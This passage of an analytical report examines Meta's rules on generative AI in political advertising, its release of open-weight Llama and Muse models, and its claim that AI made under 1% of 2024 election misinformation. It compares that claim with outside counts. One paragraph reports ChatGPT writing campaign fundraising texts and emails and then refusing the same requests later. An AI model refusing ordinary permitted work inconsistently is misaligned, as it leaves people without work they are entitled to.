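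The participants had agreed to have a conversation with a chatbot, though, unlike voters scrolling past an ad. The study is therefore stronger evidence about a chatbot on a campaign website than about text in a Facebook ad. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so a campaign that trained Llama this way could end up breaking the disinformation rule without intending to lie.

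### Fifty versions of a true message

Suppose a candidate for a US state senate voted to keep a rural hospital open. The campaign plans to run fifty truthful Facebook ads about the vote, each written for a different group, such as nurses, farmers or parents of young children.

| How the campaign writes them | Forbidden? | AI disclosure to Meta | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's text tool in Ads Manager | Yes, if the ban is still in force | None | Meta |
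| ChatGPT, under OpenAI's rules at the time of the midterms | Yes | None | OpenAI |
| Llama on the campaign's own server | No | None | Nobody outside the campaign |

The disclosure column is the same in every row because Meta's disclosure rule doesn't cover text. The ads also carry a "Paid for by" line and go into the Ad Library however the campaign writes them. A journalist could find all fifty there and notice how similar they are, but couldn't tell whether a person, ChatGPT or Llama wrote them.

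The campaign loses little from the ban in Ads Manager. The 2023 tool offered up to six rewordings at a time, so fifty versions would have taken nine rounds, and staff would still have had to add the part about nurses or farmers. They could write the same fifty messages by hand without breaking any rule.

Whether ChatGPT would help the campaign would depend partly on when the campaign asked. In late July and early August 2026, the Post asked it for fundraising texts aimed at mothers, on behalf of a female veteran running for office, and ChatGPT wrote several. Around the start of September it refused the same request. It also wrote a fundraising email for a named candidate but refused to do so later that day. According to the Post's figures in Slashdot, 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, and two had said in their filings that they used it for advertising.

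OpenAI can at least see the requests a campaign sends it. Under its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI monitors use and can cut off people who break its rules. But it doesn't see which messages the campaign publishes. Meta sees the published ads, but not the requests used to write them. Neither company has both unless the campaign or an investigator supplies what is missing.

Llama's licence allows the campaign to write all fifty versions, provided it doesn't misuse personal data or claim that a human wrote them. If the campaign emails the messages instead of running them as ads, Meta won't see those either. Meta therefore allows work it can't monitor while banning the same work in its own ad tools, the one place where it could monitor every step.

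The campaign might not gain much from this. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added little, even in a conversation where the model could respond to each person. Fifty versions might still help the campaign find one that works well with everybody, but that is less worrying than a machine that can produce exactly the right message for each voter.

### Was Meta being inconsistent?

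At first glance, Meta's policies seem inconsistent. In November 2023 it didn't let political campaigns use its generative AI ad tools even to reword a slogan, yet the same campaigns could download Llama, which could write any number of speeches, emails and scripts. If Meta wanted to keep generative AI out of political persuasion, it had restricted the less powerful product.

Llama doesn't come with targeting and reach, as a tool in Meta's ad system does, but the campaign can upload Llama's fifty messages and buy the same targeting and reach. It loses the automatic link between writing the variations and choosing who sees each one. That link is probably the best reason for treating the ad tools differently from Llama.

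Meta reviews uploaded ads, but it would also review ads written with its own tools, so review can't explain why only the tools are off limits. Review is a better defence of releasing Llama, since it gives Meta at least one chance to catch a deceptive ad before voters see it on Facebook. But CopyCop published on its own websites, where there was no review.

The wider benefits of open models are a stronger defence. A hospital can keep patient records on its own computers, a small firm can avoid paying for every request, and researchers can study a model directly. Hackenburg and colleagues could train Llama themselves because Meta had published the weights. A rule against every political use would also stop honest campaigns from using the model, including those with little money, while a network like CopyCop carried on using it.

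These are reasonable arguments for releasing Llama, but they don't make the ban and the release a coherent plan for protecting voters. The two decisions are much more consistent if Meta wanted to avoid writing political ads itself, since a campaign using Llama runs the model and chooses what to publish.

### The Muse models

With Muse, its newest family of models, Meta at first looked as if it might stop releasing weights. The first model, Muse Spark, was proprietary when it came out in April 2026, although Mark Zuckerberg promised open models later (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026).

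Meta has since released two open-weight models. Muse Glimmer, released on 10 August, has 30 billion parameters and accepts images as input but produces only text. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) describes running an 18-gigabyte version on his own computer and thought a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory would have plenty of room for it. Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it has 816 billion parameters and can run on two top-end Apple desktop computers.

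Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Meta would keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, and that Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as the reasons.

The new licences do little to restrain campaigns. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives Glimmer's licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. A separate policy may apply, since *Meta AI*, by the hosting company Baseten, mentions a "usage policy". If none does, Meta has dropped even the disinformation clause it attached to Llama. Muse Spark Open has its own licence. Riley's *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026) lists bans on military and critical infrastructure uses and a fee arrangement for large hosting companies, but mentions no rule about elections.

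Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people would run it without the protections on Meta's own services. It also tested the model for what it calls "the most severe risks", but its announcement does not mention political persuasion.

The gap for text is wider than it was in 2023. A campaign volunteer with a good laptop can run a recent Meta model and write as many tailored messages as the campaign wants, while the text tool in Ads Manager may still be off limits. Glimmer can't make pictures, so a campaign that wants a photorealistic image needs a different tool. If it uses another company's product, it has to declare the image whenever the disclosure rule covers what the image shows.

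## Meta's claim that AI made little election misinformation

A year after the ban, Meta reported that generative AI had done little harm in the 2024 elections. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, published the findings on 3 December in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections* (2024). He wrote that fact-checkers' ratings on AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during the major elections in the US, Bangladesh, Indonesia, India, Pakistan, France, the UK, South Africa, Mexico and Brazil, and for the European Parliament. Clegg cautioned that the low impact was likely to change.

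That year, Meta had removed around 20 new covert influence operations, which are networks of accounts that hide who runs them. Clegg said AI had given these networks only "incremental" gains in productivity and content. Russia was the most common source, with 39 networks removed since 2017, ahead of Iran with 31 and China with 11. Most had struggled to find a real audience.

In the month before the US election, Meta also refused 590,000 requests, or nearly 20,000 a day, for AI images of Donald Trump, JD Vance, Kamala Harris, Tim Walz and Joe Biden. The requests went to Imagine, Meta's image generator for ordinary users, so the figure is not evidence of how well the ban on the ad tools worked. Clegg did not say how many people made the requests or what they wanted the images to show. The total presumably includes harmless requests as well as deceptive ones.

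### What the 1% is a share of

The numerator is the number of ratings of AI content about political and social topics. Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024) attributes these ratings to Meta's international fact-checking partners. The denominator is everything the partners rated as misinformation in the same periods, apparently on any topic, including fake cures and celebrity death hoaxes. Clegg published neither number and gave no breakdown by country.

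As a hypothetical example, suppose fact-checkers rate 100,000 posts as misinformation, and 900 of them are political posts that the fact-checkers recognise as AI-made. That share is 0.9% in every row below.

| Invented fact | Result |
|---|---|
| Only 15,000 of the 100,000 posts are about political and social topics | AI accounts for 6% of political misinformation |
| Another 600 of the rated political posts are AI-made, but nobody notices | The true share is 1.5% |
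| People post 50,000 misleading AI items about politics | Fact-checkers miss 49,100 of them |
| Each of the 900 AI fakes gets 50,000 views, and every other rated post gets 1,000 | The AI fakes get about 31% of the views |
| Campaigns also post a million honest AI-made items | AI content is common, but none of these items counts |

The last row is close to what happened in some of the countries on Clegg's list. *AI-pocalypse Now* (Carr and Köhler, 2024), a paper for the Munich Security Conference, describes prolific use of AI by campaigns in Pakistan, Indonesia and India, including audio and video messages from candidates. A candidate's speech in a cloned voice may contain nothing false, in which case a fact-checker would have no reason to rate it.

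Fact-checkers also have to choose what to rate. Brookings' *Meta’s Oversight Board is unprepared for a historic 2024 election cycle* notes that posts in the native languages of US immigrant communities get less fact-checking than posts in English. Fact-checkers can't browse private WhatsApp conversations, so Meta helped set up a tipline in India where users could send in suspected deepfakes. If Meta removes a fake before a fact-checker rates it, the fake may never be counted.

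Fact-checkers may rate an AI fake as false without knowing that AI made it. They can establish that a riot never happened without working out how someone made the video. AI text is especially hard to identify, because a false story from a language model looks much like one from a person. CopyCop filled fake news sites using its own Llama-based models, and it would be hard to tell from the articles alone that they should count as AI content. People can also mistake an ordinary fake for AI.

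The share also doesn't reflect how many people saw each fake. A fake as widely viewed as the Haifa video would presumably have counted as one item, the same as a fake nobody saw. The share would leave out the fifty truthful hospital ads, however many votes they won.

### Could fact-checkers rate politicians?

Meta generally did not send politicians' own speech, whether in posts or ads, to its fact-checkers, a policy Clegg had defended in 2019. But it would not accept an ad, even from a politician, that contained material fact-checkers had already debunked, such as a doctored video.

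A new deepfake of an opponent would therefore normally stay out of the numerator if a candidate posted it, though it could be rated if a supporter did. But the exemption also removes politicians' ordinary falsehoods from the denominator, and these surely outnumbered their deepfakes. The exemption therefore leaves out an important source of misinformation without necessarily making the AI share look smaller.

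### What outsiders counted

Researchers outside Meta mostly agreed that AI had mattered less in 2024 than people had feared. Clegg did not release the ratings, so the researchers had to count other things.

The nearest US comparison comes from the News Literacy Project, an education nonprofit that collected viral falsehoods about the presidential election. AI was involved in 6% of its 941 examples, according to the project's *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*. The most common tactic, with 147 examples, was to assert something without evidence. The project compiled its list partly by following established fact-checkers, according to its *Misinformation Dashboard* (2024). The list excludes false claims made by the candidates themselves.

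Six per cent is at least six times Meta's figure, but all 941 falsehoods were about the election, while Meta's figure is a share of all the misinformation that fact-checkers rated. If AI also made up 6% of political misinformation on Meta, its share of that total would be under 1% only if politics accounted for less than about a sixth of it. That seems rather low for an election period, especially as Clegg's category included "social topics". Both figures could still be right, because the 6% covers a single election across the internet and Meta's figure covers many elections on its own platforms.

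Fact-checkers in Europe produced a figure closer to Meta's. *Part of the problem and part of the solution*, an undated article from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), reports that about 1.3% of fact-checks by EDMO's network of fact-checking organisations mention AI. The network's total covers all topics, as Meta's denominator seems to. The figure is decent support for the claim that the share was low, though it isn't a count of election content or of posts on Meta.

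The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, identified 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election and 11 in the French and European elections combined, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). The institute found "far higher" but still relatively moderate volumes in the US race, according to *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, a summary of the research by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

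In January 2025, Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute told a UK parliamentary committee that there was no conclusive evidence that AI misinformation had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)* gave two main reasons. There was little misleading AI content compared with, for example, false statements by influencers and politicians, and people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them.

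This supports Clegg on the effect of AI as well as the amount, but the institute's case counts can't be used to check the 1% figure because they have no denominator. They also depend heavily on what the researchers decide to include. For France alone, a study by the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) found 14 AI cases in 482 news articles from January to early July 2024. It included parody and voter profiling, whereas the Turing count covered viral disinformation and deepfakes. *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), by the International Panel on the Information Environment, lists 215 incidents from the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. It relied on media reports, so it would miss any incident that no journalist noticed.

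Stockwell also described harms that a count of fact-checked posts would mostly leave out. People made deepfake pornography of female UK politicians, some of whom said it left them feeling sick. A real parliamentary candidate received online abuse because his edited profile picture led people to think he was fake. In the US, according to Gilbert + Tobin, some people claimed that Biden's genuine television address about leaving the race was AI-generated. A fact-checker could rate that claim false, but it would not add to the count of AI content because the address was real.

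### Did Meta's rules keep the figure low?

Clegg wrote that Meta's existing policies and processes had "proved sufficient to reduce the risk around generative AI content". The 1% figure can't establish that the policies reduced the risk, because there is no comparable figure for Meta without them.

The ban on the ad tools probably made little difference, since political advertisers could upload AI images made elsewhere and most of what fact-checkers rate is ordinary posts. The disclosure rule required a notice but did not keep AI content off the platform. Meta's refusal to generate images of the candidates may have prevented some fakes, but people could still make them with another company's image generator.

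AI doesn't seem to have been much more prominent elsewhere, as it should have been if Meta's rules were the main reason for the low share. The News Literacy Project's list covered more than Facebook and Instagram, and AI was still a small part of it. Two of the largest falsehoods of the US campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief, did not depend on AI to spread, as the security expert Bruce Schneier noted in PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

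Some evidence supports Meta. Clegg reported that several influence operations had moved much of their activity to platforms with fewer safeguards. Fake videos about the US election, which US intelligence linked to Russia, appeared on X and Telegram instead of Meta's apps. Meta's enforcement probably pushed some operators away. But Clegg also said Meta finds these networks by how the accounts behave, whether or not AI made their posts, so this evidence supports its work against fake accounts more than its rules on AI.

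One rival explanation is that people who wanted to deceive voters didn't need AI. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They classed 39 of the 78 as not deceptive, including satire, chatbot mistakes and a candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

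People were already using these cheaper methods. One video used actors to accuse Harris of a hit-and-run. In India, someone cut the word "not" out of a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. Kapoor and Narayanan cite evidence that such "cheap fakes" were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes in Bangladesh.

AI can be cheaper still. The fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire cost $1 and took 20 minutes to make, according to Poynter (2024), while a few hundred dollars per item adds up for anyone who wants thousands. But reposting an old riot photo with a new caption is free, and so is making something up. In 2024 that was probably enough to keep the AI share low.

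Kapoor and Narayanan's other explanation is that demand limits misinformation. People look for claims that fit what they already believe and don't much care how well they are produced, so more fakes compete for the attention of the same partisans. The Turing Institute's tracking of three prominent US deepfakes fits this fairly well. The ten most influential accounts sharing a parody video of Harris all belonged to prominent right-leaning figures, and none looked like a bot. The video peaked after Elon Musk shared it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* adds that mass persuasion is generally difficult and that microtargeting has limited effects.

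Limited demand for misinformation is a good explanation for why AI changed few votes, but a weaker one for Meta's figure. If people want only so much misinformation, that limits the total but doesn't determine how much of it comes from AI. The AI share could rise from 1% to 50% without voters being any more deceived, if people used AI to make the fakes they would otherwise have made by hand. Kapoor and Narayanan think the argument applies best to close, polarised races, where both sides already have plenty of ways to reach voters. A local contest with little press coverage may be different.

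### After fact-checking ended in the US

In January 2025, about five weeks after Clegg's post, Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the US and move to Community Notes. Users write and rate short notes that add context to a post, and a note appears only if contributors who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta says anyone in the US over 18 can apply to contribute if their account is more than six months old, is in good standing, and has a verified phone number or two-factor authentication.

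Without fact-checkers' ratings, Meta can't repeat the 2024 measurement in the US. It could count notes about AI content, but the result would be hard to compare with the old one. A deepfake that one party's supporters want to believe may never get a note, because a note needs support from both sides. The new system is broader in one respect, since contributors can add notes to politicians' posts. The Turing researchers had also recommended tools for community fact-checking, arguing that professionals can't keep up.

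In its plan for the 2026 midterms, Meta says it has removed 200 influence networks since 2017 but gives no new figure for AI's share of misinformation. The Wesleyan Media Project's count of AI-made midterm ads doesn't measure that share, because an ad can use AI without being false.

Meta has handed more of its moderation to AI. By June 2026, language models had replaced people on about half of its review requests, according to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, called reliance on automated and crowdsourced systems during an election "an untested proposition". In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained that Meta's automatic translation had turned comments calling his opponent Flávio Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" into "future president". Meta blamed technical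 errors. Such mistranslations can mislead voters without anyone posting a fake, and Clegg's measure did not appear to cover them.

CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* says comprehensive data on deepfakes in the 2025 elections is unavailable because news coverage declined. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, describes financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout and more sophisticated fakes that were harder to debunk. Agência Brasil (2026) reported that the Brazilian fact-checking outlet Lupa examined 1,294 fact-checks in at least ten languages and found that 81.2% of the AI cases dated from January 2024 to March 2026. Elections were among the most common subjects. This suggests rapid growth, but it doesn't show AI's share of all misinformation.

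EDMO does track that share, though for all topics, not just elections. Each month it sends its member organisations a questionnaire about the disinformation they have found, as it explained to the EESC, an EU advisory body. In October 2025, 210 of their 1,722 fact-checks concerned AI content, and EDMO (2025) called this 12% share a record. The share was 14% in the next monthly brief (EDMO, 2025) and almost 16% in December, or 252 of 1,605 fact-checks (EDMO, 2026). After a drop in May 2026, it was 15% in June, according to EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026).

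EDMO attributed the June increase mainly to AI videos of football fans, many of them sexualised, so the figure doesn't measure election misinformation. Fact-checkers may also have become better at spotting AI or more inclined to write about it, but those changes would have to be very large to explain a rise from about 1% to about 15%. Clegg was probably right to caution that the low impact might not last, at least in terms of the amount of AI misinformation.
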